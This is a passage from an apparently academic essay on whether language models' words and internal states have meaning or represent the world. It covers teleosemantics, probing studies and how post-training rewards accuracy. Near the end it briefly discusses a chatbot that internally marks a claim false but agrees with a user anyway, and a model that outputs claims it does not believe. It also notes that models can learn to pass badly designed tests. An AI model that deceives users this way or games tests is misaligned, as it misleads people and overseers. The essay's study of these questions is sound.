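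This leaves Hattiangadi and Schoubye with a difficulty. If the necessary intention only connects an internal representation to a word, speakers plausibly need it, but models may have it too. If it requires an aim to be understood by an audience, models more plausibly lack it, but it is doubtful that words need it to be meaningful, since people who mutter to themselves or send a message to the wrong person still produce meaningful sentences.

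### Ersatz meaning

Anyone who argues that outputs are meaningless has to explain why they seem meaningful and why people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare chatbot outputs to an ant's trail that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader who treats the trail as a sentence in effect pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, though if pressed the reader would agree that it means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning that a reader supplies in this way ersatz meaning, and think that chatbot outputs have only this kind.

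Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in the reply, so a reader who took it to mean sports equipment would not be misunderstanding anything. But that reading would make the sentence obviously false, while taking "bat" to mean the animal would give her a relevant answer and possibly new knowledge. Their view is therefore consistent with their claim that people gain knowledge from chatbots, though not by testimony.

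This concession makes the ant a poor comparison. The ant's trail looks like English by luck, and its next trail will almost certainly be a squiggle. A chatbot can produce thousands of relevant sentences in a row because its outputs depend on what people have written. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that tree rings are also informative without being sentences, but people learn a tree's age by knowing how rings form, whereas they learn from a chatbot's reply by reading it as English. The pretence works so well because the ersatz meaning of a sentence nearly always matches what it would mean if a person had written it.

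### The same text with different meanings

Lederman and Mahowald would say that this dependence on human writing gives the outputs derivative meaning, because models are causally sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers, but in English\*, a language with the grammar of English and very different meanings. A model trained on those texts would plausibly learn the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

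But the thought experiment changes what the texts mean while keeping them intelligible. Speakers of English\* could read their model's outputs as easily as English speakers read theirs. To test whether outputs depend on the training text being intelligible, one would have to train a model on text that nobody could understand, such as scrambled sentences, and that model would produce different outputs.

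Keeping the text the same also prevents meaning from affecting the model through what people write. People write that bats fly out of caves partly because of what "bat" means, and if it meant "teapot" they would write different things. One could use the same method to "show" that a mercury thermometer is insensitive to temperature, by imagining that the temperature changes but the mercury's volume doesn't. A photocopier would also fail the test, since it would make identical copies in both communities. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson's text means.

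People who learn from testimony can also fail the test. Luke got the name "Peano" from one short article. Suppose everyone had always used the name for a different man, but the article had contained the same words. Luke would have sent the same message, and it would have been about the other man. If failing the test made a word meaningless, Luke's "Peano" would be meaningless, and so would most of the names people know only from history books.

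Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that Luke's word gets its meaning from his intention to use the name as the article did, so it doesn't matter that he fails the test. But then the test adds nothing to their original claim that people have such intentions and models don't. A better answer is that Luke would fail the test only for some words. He learned "cup" by drinking from cups, and if the word had meant "cloud", he would have learned it differently. A model trained only on text would fail for every word. But this difference between Luke and the model concerns contact with the world rather than intentions. The lack of such contact was Harnad's reason for doubting that text alone gives meaning.

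## Meaning from the relations among words

A model trained only on text has never encountered a cup or a cloud, but it has learned a great deal about how the words "cup" and "cloud" relate to other words. If those relations give a word its meaning, a model may not need contact with the world to use the word meaningfully. This view of meaning underlies conceptual role semantics, the theory that an expression's meaning depends on the part it plays in reasoning.

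The theory works best for "and". An introductory logic course gives two rules for it:

1. From "A" and "B" as separate premises, infer "A and B".
2. From "A and B", infer "A", and likewise infer "B".

Someone who reasons in line with these rules means *and*, whether she uses "and", "und" or a symbol. The word doesn't name an object, so she doesn't need to have encountered one to use the word with that meaning.

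### Justice and postage stamps

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply the theory to ordinary words. They think Bender and Koller's octopus argument relies on an unsupported assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice" although they can't point to it, and "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine could exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" seems to depend little on what stamps look like, since a country could make its stamps out of clear glass or sell them entirely online. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered, so the meaning of "stamp" is tied to those of "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

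On this view, a model that connects "postage stamp" with related words in the right ways has part of the term's meaning. A model can learn these connections from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produced. They don't claim that models have everything people have. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not others.

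Piantadosi and Hill's examples show that a word or phrase can have meaning without referring to an object, but not that words would have meaning if none of them referred to objects. "Perpetual motion machine" makes sense partly because machines exist and some of them move. Millière and Buckner also point out that the philosopher Ned Block, whom Piantadosi and Hill follow, required conceptual roles to connect perception with behaviour, and a language model has neither perception nor behaviour in any straightforward sense.

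### Colours, places and pictures

If models learn relations among words, researchers can check whether these match relations among things. Colour is a convenient test because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) measured how similar the vectors for each pair of 18 common colour words were in three language models. They compared the results with the perceived similarity of the colours, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. With every colour word placed in the same set of sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.24. The match was modest but statistically significant, and it disappeared when they shuffled the colours. A much simpler method, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23.

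Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether GPT-3 could name colours after seeing some examples. GPT-3 took only text, so they represented each colour by three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. In one test, the prompt included the names of the main colours and many shades of red, and GPT-3 had to name a shade of blue. It got 23 per cent of such names right, under a lenient rule that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". No smaller model got more than 11 per cent.

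GPT-3 might have memorised tables of colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space. "Red" then named some other colour, but the relations among the names stayed the same. GPT-3 still got 21 per cent right, compared with 11 per cent when they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations.

Models also encode something like a map and a timeline. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from models' activations. Along certain dimensions, the activations for an event fell between those for earlier and later events.

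Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, compared 14 language models with 14 image models. For each concept, they averaged an image model's vectors for many pictures, and separately averaged a language model's vectors for the word in many Wikipedia sentences. They used 70 per cent of the concepts to find the rotation that best lined up the two sets of vectors and tested it on the rest. In the best cases, the right word was among the 100 candidates nearest to the image vector, out of 79,059, about 64 per cent of the time. Their baselines all scored below 1 per cent. But the 100 nearest words cover a broad category, and the right word was among the nearest ten for at most about one concept in five.

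Li and colleagues argue that language models and image models must resemble each other because both model the world, which is all their training has in common. But most of their image models had learned to sort pictures into categories chosen by people, and the image models trained without such labels matched the language models least well. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from the way people classify things.

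### Whether text and image models are converging

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge towards a shared representation of reality as they improve, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each one, they found the ten most similar images according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many images on the first list had their captions on the second.

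Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more images. The average overlap between image and language models fell from 13.5 per cent with 1,024 items to 0.8 per cent with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car because there is no other car. In a large one, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Two image models, or two language models, still overlapped by between 35 and 62 per cent in the larger collections.

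An overlap of 0.8 per cent is still more than 10,000 times what chance would produce. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions improved the overlap only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the difference. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports much better agreement on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

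The newest evidence is more favourable to convergence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated which change to a language model's activations would most increase its tendency to output each word. They did the same for the categories of 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. They fitted a rotation between the two sets of changes using some of the categories, then tested it on 120 others. In all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, adding a word's rotated change to the classifier's activations made the classifier favour the category it names, and the reverse also worked.

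This is better evidence than similar vectors alone, because the borrowed change affected what the receiving model did. But it had only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own change, and about two thirds of that effect also went to closely related categories. The classifiers had also learned their categories from people's labels. Image models trained without labels did not seem to match language models in this way, although their activations did resemble each other.

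Similar vectors are also weak evidence of similar conceptual roles, since a conceptual role consists largely of inferences. Two models could place "stamp" near "letter" and still draw different conclusions about whether a letter will arrive. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models agree mostly in how they process their input, and that they agree most on hard problems, where their reasoning fails.

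### Newman's objection

Even if the match between words and the world were perfect, the same structure could fit more than one set of things. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's structural account of our knowledge of the world.

Imagine a learner who knows only that "north", "east", "south" and "west" stand for four directions, each a quarter-turn clockwise from the one before, with "west" leading back to "north". There are 24 ways to pair the words with the directions, and four of them make everything the learner knows true:

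| Word | Pairing 1 | Pairing 2 | Pairing 3 | Pairing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "north" | north | east | south | west |
| "east" | east | south | west | north |
| "south" | south | west | north | east |
| "west" | west | north | east | south |

More text would help narrow down the pairings. If "sun" and "rises" already stand for the sun and rising, "The sun rises in the east" is true only on the first pairing. Real vocabularies have so many relations among their words that few pairings of this kind may fit them all. Koepke and colleagues cite Schnaus and colleagues (2025), who matched images with words without any paired examples, though only on small sets of categories.

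Newman's objection is more fundamental, because a learner who has only structure doesn't know that the words stand for directions. "North", "east", "south" and "west" could instead stand for a cup, a spoon, a key and a coin, and "is a quarter-turn clockwise from" could stand for a relation that holds only between the spoon and the cup, the key and the spoon, the coin and the key, and the cup and the coin. Everything the learner knows would still be true. This relation is artificial, but it has the right structure, and one can invent such relations for any vocabulary if there are enough objects. Without some limit on which relations count, the claim that a model's states share the world's structure means little more than that the world contains enough things.

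The colour experiments avoid triviality because the researchers chose a natural relation, perceived similarity, before looking for a match. But the match still depends on the researchers' choice. The rotated colours illustrate this difficulty, since GPT-3 did almost as well when "red" named some other colour. The relations it had learned among colour words helped it extend the examples, but the examples determined which colours the words stood for.

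Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between two models can't determine what either model's states represent. Suppose an image model responds to a horse in poor light as it does to a dog. We can't tell whether that response is a mistake by comparing the image model with a language model that has a similar arrangement of concepts.

Something must therefore connect the structure to particular things. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) suggests counting only relations that the system uses. Williams similarly requires that the system exploit the match in a way that explains its success at a task, and training might select states because they make this possible. Williams adds that a match with the world may be a by-product of a match with something else, such as patterns in text, that explains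 the model's behaviour more directly. Another option is that the chain of use determines the objects, so that "north" refers to north because English speakers have used it that way. The relations would then help to explain how a model can use the word well, but not why the word refers to that direction.

### The electrical AND-gate

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that following the two rules for "and" is enough to give a chatbot's "and" a meaning, even though the word doesn't stand for an object and so might seem to escape Newman's objection. They grant that the rules correctly describe what "and" means. But an AND-gate, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high, has the same structure as "and", and it could be part of an electrical panel that represents nothing. They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if the things it joins can be true or false,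 which they think a chatbot's sentences can't be.

The same gate can stand for "and" or "or", depending on what high voltage means. If it means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, as with "and". If it means "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, as with "or".

One reply is that logical words need only their role in inference to have meaning, and that a gate has no such role because it doesn't infer anything. Anyone who accepts "A and B" has to accept "A", but someone who accepts "A or B" doesn't have to, so the inferences distinguish "and" from "or" even though the circuit doesn't.

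This is a good reply about "and", but it assumes that there are already sentences with content to accept, and the role of "and" can't supply that content. The AND-gate objection therefore depends on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's wider argument that a chatbot's sentences are meaningless. If "Peano was Italian" and "Peano taught in Turin" already have truth conditions when a chatbot outputs them, following the two rules is plausibly enough for "and" to join them.

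### Coherent falsehoods

Relations among claims can expose some factual errors. "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic in 1940" conflicts with the fact that he died in 1932. The same sentence with the date 1931 fits his life, since he was still alive and had published famous axioms for arithmetic. It still conflicts with what historians say about Gödel, but changing those claims too would remove the conflict. If someone swapped the two men's names in every history of logic, the sentences would fit together as well as they do now, but many would be false. A model trained on those histories could be coherent and still be wrong about who proved what.

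A theory that equates a word's meaning with its role has trouble calling this an error. In the altered histories, "Peano" has the role that "Gödel" has in ours. If the role determines whom the name is about, "Peano proved incompleteness" is a true sentence about Gödel, which is the result that counted against the description theory. Correcting the model would also change the role of "Peano", and therefore its meaning, so the old and new outputs would not contradict each other. Millière and Buckner include the threat that any revision changes every meaning among the well-known problems for theories of this kind, along with the difficulty of deriving truth conditions from roles.

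Piantadosi and Hill can avoid this result because they allow reference to be part of a name's role. But then the relations among words in the altered histories can't make "Peano" refer to Peano, since those relations fit Gödel better.

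## How training could make a model's internal states represent the world

The relations among a model's internal states can't show that it is wrong about Peano, so the standard of correctness has to come from somewhere else. Many philosophers of mind look for it in a state's function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept our ancestors alive and so explains why we have hearts. According to teleosemantics, an internal state can similarly have the function of carrying information about something, and it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have defended versions of this theory.

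### Information, use and selection

The versions differ in detail, but as Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise them, they broadly agree that a state represents something if it meets three conditions:

1. The state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. The system uses the state because it carries that information.
3. Evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying it.

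Millière and Buckner use a frog to explain why the third condition is necessary. When a fly crosses the frog's field of view, certain nerve cells fire and the frog's tongue shoots out. The firing carries information about flies, and the frog uses it to feed itself. But a passing bee sometimes sets off the same cells. As with Joan, who took a fox for a cat, the first two conditions alone would not make this an error, because the firing could mean "a fly or a bee is there". But frogs have these cells because the cells helped their ancestors catch flies, not because they sometimes fired at bees. So the cells' function is to detect flies, and they fail at it when they fire at a bee.

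Even so, this history doesn't fully settle what a state represents. The frog's ancestors caught flies by snapping at small dark moving things, so "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" all seem to fit. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this worry is misguided, because they see theories of content as scientific explanations that needn't answer every metaphysical question. That may be enough for frogs, but with a language model, the choice between two similar contents can determine whether an internal state was in error.

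### A test for misrepresentation

Once a theory such as teleosemantics supplies a standard of correctness, Millière and Buckner think researchers can use probes and interventions to test whether a particular mistake was a misrepresentation. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". The subject is "key", so the verb should be "is", but "cabinets" is nearer to the verb and may have misled the model. Researchers could then:

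1. Train a probe to read from the model's activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, using sentences for which they know the answer.
2. Apply the probe to the sentence about the key. If it reads "plural", the internal state has the wrong value.
3. Change the activations so that the probe reads "singular", while leaving other information alone.
4. Check whether the model now outputs "is".

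If it does, the researchers have good but not conclusive evidence that the model represented the subject as plural and that this caused the wrong verb. If the probe had read "singular" from the start, the error would more likely have come from how the model used that information. A frog can fail in the same two ways, because its cells may fire in response to a bee, or they may detect a fly that the frog then misses.

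The state might be about the next verb rather than the subject, since changing it would correct the output in either case. Researchers could reduce this doubt by checking whether the same change affects other words that must agree with the subject, such as a later "it" or "them".

### Othello-GPT

Grammatical number is a feature of language, so passing this test would not show that a model represents anything beyond language. The best-known evidence that a model could do so comes from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small model, Othello-GPT, trained on written records of Othello games. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can change many squares.

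The training data consisted only of lists of Othello moves, such as "C4", with no rules or description of a board. Othello has far too many possible games for a model to memorise. Even so, the researchers could use a probe to read the positions of the discs from the model's activations.

They needed a fairly complicated probe, because a simple linear one that looked for black, white and empty squares was right only about 75 per cent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the model encoded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it was black or white. Linear probes trained to look for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time. A linear probe on an untrained network never got above 37 per cent.

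They also tested whether the model used this information. In 1,000 positions, they changed the activations as if a disc had switched sides, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it. The original researchers had found that such changes worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the model could not have been recalling similar games.

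The model could sometimes predict legal moves without first computing the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. The model may have used a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Changing the encoded board still changed the predictions in these positions.

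Later research suggests that Othello-GPT works out the board with many local rules that sometimes conflict, which Millière and Buckner call a "bag of heuristics", rather than with one compact procedure. For example, one neuron helps to mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. This rule sometimes gives the wrong result, which later layers correct.

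This counts against the model having a single, consistent grasp of the rules of Othello, but it is still compatible with the model representing the board, because the three conditions don't require an elegant method. A shopkeeper who adds up bills using a jumble of tricks still represents the prices. Planning would require more, and Millière and Buckner note there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out possible future moves to find a way to win.

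### Whether predicting text is enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively conclude that training a model only to predict the next token can give some of its states the function of tracking something other than text. They reason that people can describe the same situation in an enormous number of ways, so a model would predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Because training favours efficient prediction, it may favour states that track the situation. They expect this only in limited domains, such as games, where the text follows strict rules.

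Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves so far completely determine the position of the discs, so a model that tracks the position correctly will always be right about which moves can come next. Most text isn't like this. Training rewards a model for predicting what the writer wrote, even if the writer was wrong. If the training data includes Luke's mistaken article about Peano, training rewards the model for giving "Peano" a high probability as the name of the person who proved incompleteness.

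For this reason, Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that predicting text could give states the function of representing the world, though he has since modified his position. Grindrod imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model could still learn to predict the next word well, so successful prediction is not enough to give its states content about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that prediction selects for such content in special cases could still be true.

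Where the facts about Peano differ from what people write about him, training a model to predict text does not favor internal states that track the facts. Most of what people write about Peano is accurate, so a state that tracked the facts of his life would help the model predict most of it. But a state that tracked what people write about him would help the model predict the mistaken texts as well as the accurate ones.

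### Training for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument, which they published in its final form in February 2026, therefore concerns post-training. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Post-training rewards a model for accurate answers.
2. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is, and not only on what people write.
3. Training therefore keeps some internal states because they carry information about the world that helps the model answer accurately.
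4. A state that training keeps for carrying information about something has the function of carrying it.
5. So some of the model's states represent the world, and they can misrepresent it.

The argument does not require the model to be very accurate. A heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping, and a model that often hallucinates could still have states whose function is to track the facts.

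The argument depends on what post-training actually rewards. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate it with direct preference optimisation, a method in which a judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the more truthful one. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to reduce this quantity:

−log σ(β[log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

Here A is the answer the judge preferred and B is the other one. The model's current probability of giving an answer is p, and its probability before this training began is p₀. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. Reducing the quantity makes A more likely relative to B. The formula has no term for whether the answers are true, so truth affects training only through the judge's choice.

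Judges sometimes choose wrongly. Suppose they make 1,000 comparisons and prefer the false answer in 50 of them because it looks more convincing. A state that perfectly tracked the facts would favour the rewarded answer in 950 comparisons, and one that perfectly tracked what judges find convincing would favour it in all 1,000. If a state's function depends on what training rewards, its function might be to track what judges find convincing rather than the facts.

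A defender could point out that the judges' opinions are usually right because the judges know the facts. The facts then help explain why training kept the state, just as flies help explain why frogs have their cells, even though only light reaches the cells directly. This is a good reply, but the comparison with the frog fails in cases of error, because a model gets the full reward for a convincing falsehood, whereas a frog gets nothing to eat when it snaps at a pellet.

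Better judges who check their sources would narrow the gap between what looks accurate and what is accurate. Developers could also appeal to their intention that post-training produce accuracy, since Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may give some artificial systems their functions. But the aboutness of the model's states would then look derived rather than original. Without that appeal, teleosemantics supports the claim that post-training gives states content about the world more strongly than it supports any precise account of what that content is. Even a state that tracked people's opinions about Peano would be about something outside the text, namely those opinions.

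It also matters which states post-training selects. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy. If no judge ever compared two answers about Peano, training may have favoured a more general feature of the model, such as a tendency to repeat well-attested claims instead of inventing plausible ones, without selecting any state for carrying information about Peano himself.

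Grindrod objects that post-training is a relatively marginal procedure. Pretrained models were already impressive, so it would be odd if this extra step were what gave them aboutness. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system can be impressive without having content, and that some very simple organisms have states with content. They are right that a small change to a system can introduce a new standard of success. But a small change may also leave most of the system's states as they were, so the objection still casts doubt on how much of a model could gain content through post-training.

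### Whether the contact with the world is borrowed

Cojocariu accepts that training involves real selection but argues that it is the wrong kind. A frog that misses too many flies goes hungry. It needs the flies it detects, and both detecting and eating them put it in contact with the world. In post-training, only the judges have that contact. A judge reads some text, compares it with her own beliefs and sends back a score. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is derived from hers.

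This combines two complaints, that the model's standard of success comes from other people and that its contact with the world does too. The first seems harmless. A sniffer dog has no use for explosives, and its standard of success comes entirely from the handler who rewards it for finding them. Yet it would be strange to deny that the dog can detect explosives, or that it makes a mistake when it sits down beside a suitcase that contains none. So a state can get its function from somebody else's standard. But the dog smells the explosives for itself, whereas the model has only other people's words about Peano, so the complaint has to be about the model's secondhand contact with the world.

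Cojocariu distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. A frog's fly-detecting cells are coupled to the fly, because they stop firing when it leaves. Fires are part of the causal ancestry of a model's states, because people who had seen fires wrote about them, but the states don't change when a fire goes out. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers soon change how they use "outside", because going outside without protection would kill them. The model learned from texts written on Earth, so it may still suggest stepping outside for fresh air.

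This example shows well that a model can be out of date. It is weaker evidence that the model's states aren't about the world, because people's beliefs go out of date too. A sailor who has been at sea for a year may still believe that his local pub is open, and his belief is about the pub even if the pub closed months ago. People can also think about Peano, although he is dead and can no longer affect their beliefs, so aboutness doesn't require present coupling.

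Cojocariu could reply that the sailor once stood in the pub and that people who think about Peano have met other men, whereas a model has never been coupled to anything it represents. This reply again depends on the claim that all reference rests on earlier encounters with the world. The position is coherent, but it adds a requirement to the three conditions rather than showing that models fail them.

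### Controllers and accidental duplicates

The opposite worry is that the three conditions are too easy to meet. A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post compares a model with a PID controller, a device that can keep an oven at a set temperature by repeatedly measuring how far the oven is from that temperature and adjusting the heat. The controller's states carry information about the oven, the controller uses that information, and engineers chose its settings because they worked well. The reader asks how a language model is different, since people also decide what counts as success for it.

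One possible difference is that engineers choose the controller's sensor and know what each quantity inside it stands for, whereas a language model's useful states come from training, and researchers have to discover afterwards what they track. This makes it less plausible that the model's states are about things only because someone interprets them that way. But if an algorithm designed the controller, few people would be more willing to say that it had thoughts about ovens.

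A defender of teleosemantics can accept that some controllers have states with very simple content. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that cells in the brain can represent edges without understanding anything about them. Someone who thinks this standard is too low is probably asking for original intentionality in Keshet's sense, which requires a state to mean something to the subject who has it. Teleosemantics can't show that a controller or a language model has intentionality of that kind.

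The reliance on history also implies that two identical models could differ in whether their internal states represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot exactly. The two models would give the same answers, and every probe and intervention would give the same results on both. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states would represent nothing, because no process selected them for anything. Even a little further training would begin to give them functions.

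To critics, this suggests that content, on such a theory, doesn't help explain what a model does, since the model would do the same things without it. Defenders can answer that some real differences are historical. A perfect forgery of a banknote can be spent like a genuine one, but its origin still makes it a forgery. The case does mean that researchers can never settle whether a model's states have content just by looking inside it. They also need to know how it was trained and what the training rewarded.

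### Functions of words instead of internal states

Grindrod thinks it is a mistake to look for content in the model's internal states, because the question is whether its words have meaning. Millikan's theory also applies to words. On her account, people keep reproducing a word because speakers and hearers both benefit when it is used and responded to in the usual way. A sentence that states something has the function of giving the hearer a true belief, and it gets this function from the earlier uses it descends from, regardless of what the speaker is thinking.

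According to Grindrod, a model's outputs belong to the same line. Its training text records people using words for these purposes, which help explain where the words occur in the text and therefore why the model outputs them. The purposes play no part in explaining an ant's trail that happens to look like a word. On this view, the sentence "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" fails at its function of giving readers a true belief, and it can have that function even if nothing inside the model represents Peano.

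Grindrod doesn't extend this to a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one, because such a program captures too little of why people use words as they do. This restriction is hard to justify on Millikan's theory. If the program outputs "dog" because people have often written "dog" after "the", then that word also descends from earlier uses, and people kept using it partly because of its function. It would be more consistent to say that the simple program produces meaningful words but rarely combines them into meaningful sentences, which is roughly what Lederman and Mahowald say about random copying.

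Applying the theory to words avoids the problem of what judges reward, because people gave sentences the function of stating things long before post-training existed. This can explain why the sentence about Peano is false, but it doesn't show whether the model got something wrong.

### Robots and automatically checked answers

Some recent systems learn from more than people's opinions of text. Robot models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA start from a pretrained model and learn to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, the robot's own bodily states and records of its actions. They argue that training selects some of these models' internal states because they help a robot succeed. For example, if a state misrepresents where a cup is, the robot will fail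 to grasp it.

By contrast, they doubt that adding pictures has the same effect. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with their captions, so its states have no obvious function beyond matching. For the same reason, a model trained on the imaginary sensorigraph's recordings might have no more content than one trained on text.

For robots, it matters whether training depends on real outcomes. A model that only learns to imitate recordings of people guiding a robot arm succeeds when its movements match theirs, and those people have already found out which movements pick up a cup. This is close to predicting text. If training rewards the robot only when it lifts the cup, an attempt that looks right but fails gets no reward, and the robot is in much the same position as the frog. The content it gains this way would be about cups, positions and weights, so it would help little with claims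 about the history of logic.

Developers also train language models on problems that a program can check. For example, a program can run the code a model writes and reward the model only if the code passes a set of tests. No judge has to find the code convincing, so this largely avoids rewarding what merely looks accurate. A model can still learn to pass badly designed tests without solving the task. But this kind of training gives good reason to think that some of the model's states have the function of tracking what a piece of code will do.

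Automatic checking supports a much weaker conclusion when the program only compares the model's answer with a stored one. If the question is who proved the incompleteness theorems, someone had to look up the answer, "Gödel", and write it down. If the stored answer were wrong, the program would reward a false answer every time the model gave it. Automatic checking therefore replaces human opinion only where a computer can produce the relevant fact itself, as when it runs code or does arithmetic. In other cases, it relies on human opinion recorded in advance.

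### Which part of an agent bears the content

Search and other tools give a model something like the present coupling that Cojocariu finds missing. If a town council changes the date of a meeting on its website, a chatbot that looks up the page can give the new date without further training. On Mars, it could read that morning's safety notice. This coupling runs through text and fails if the text is wrong, but a person who has never visited the town depends on the website in the same way. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is coupled more directly, because it can change the program as well as find out about it.

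This also matters for Grindrod, who uses Gareth Evans's distinction between the producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal with the thing named and can add new information about it, while consumers only use what producers have passed on. Grindrod counts language models as consumers. That is plausible for "Peano", but an agent that creates a file, names it and repeatedly tests what the file does seems more like a producer for that name.

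Giving a model tools does not by itself satisfy the third condition. If nobody trained the model to use search results accurately, they affect its states but have not shaped the functions of those states. A model trained on the outcomes of its searches would be more likely to satisfy the condition.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of an agent built on a language model would bear the content. It could be the language model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that lasts for hours. They suggest that different parts might get their content from different histories. Suppose an agent reads a website and saves the note "meeting moved to Tuesday" in a file, and an hour later the model reads the note and updates a calendar. Training shaped the model's states but not the file, whose sentence plausibly has content the way any written note does.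 If the date is wrong, researchers would have to find out whether the error came from the website, the note or the model's reading of it.

Even within a single network, it can be hard to say what counts as one state. *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* (Mace, 2025) raises this difficulty about brains. Some philosophers take a relaxed view of what neural states represent but insist that the states themselves are real, because scientists can find the same pattern of activity in different systems. Mace objects that it is unclear which measure determines whether two patterns are the same. Language model researchers have the advantage of being able to record every activation exactly, but they still have to decide which differences between two sets of activations to ignore.

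### Whether the content matches human concepts

If a model's states do have content, people may not have words for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the content could be partly or wholly "alien", because what training rewarded differs from what shaped human concepts. Othello-GPT is a mild example. Researchers first looked for the categories people see when they watch a game, black and white discs, but the model encoded "mine" and "yours".

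Suppose the state that leads a chatbot to output "Peano" tracks something like *logicians whom textbooks mention in connection with the foundations of arithmetic*, rather than Peano specifically. When a user asks who proved the incompleteness theorems, the state becomes active. This activation is correct given what the state tracks, since the question is about such a logician, but the chatbot then outputs the wrong name from the group. Its answer is false because "Peano" refers to Peano in English, even though the model didn't represent Peano as having proved the theorems. The mistake occurred because the question requires distinguishing Peano from Gödel, and the state doesn't do so.

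## Whether models have internal states that track truth

A chatbot may have an internal state that represents Peano but none that represents any claim about him as true. Suppose two chatbots output "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". In the first, an internal state marks this claim as true. In the second, the corresponding state marks it as false, but the user has said she is sure Peano proved it, and post-training has made the chatbot likely to agree with users. Better information about the history of logic might correct the first chatbot's mistake, but it wouldn't help the second, which already marks the claim as false.

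*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes three possibilities for a model that developers have trained to output that the sky is green. The model might still believe otherwise, in which case it is lying by the paper's definition. It might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might have learned to produce the words as a reflex, without marking them as true or false. The output is the same in all three cases, so researchers have looked for the difference in models' activations.

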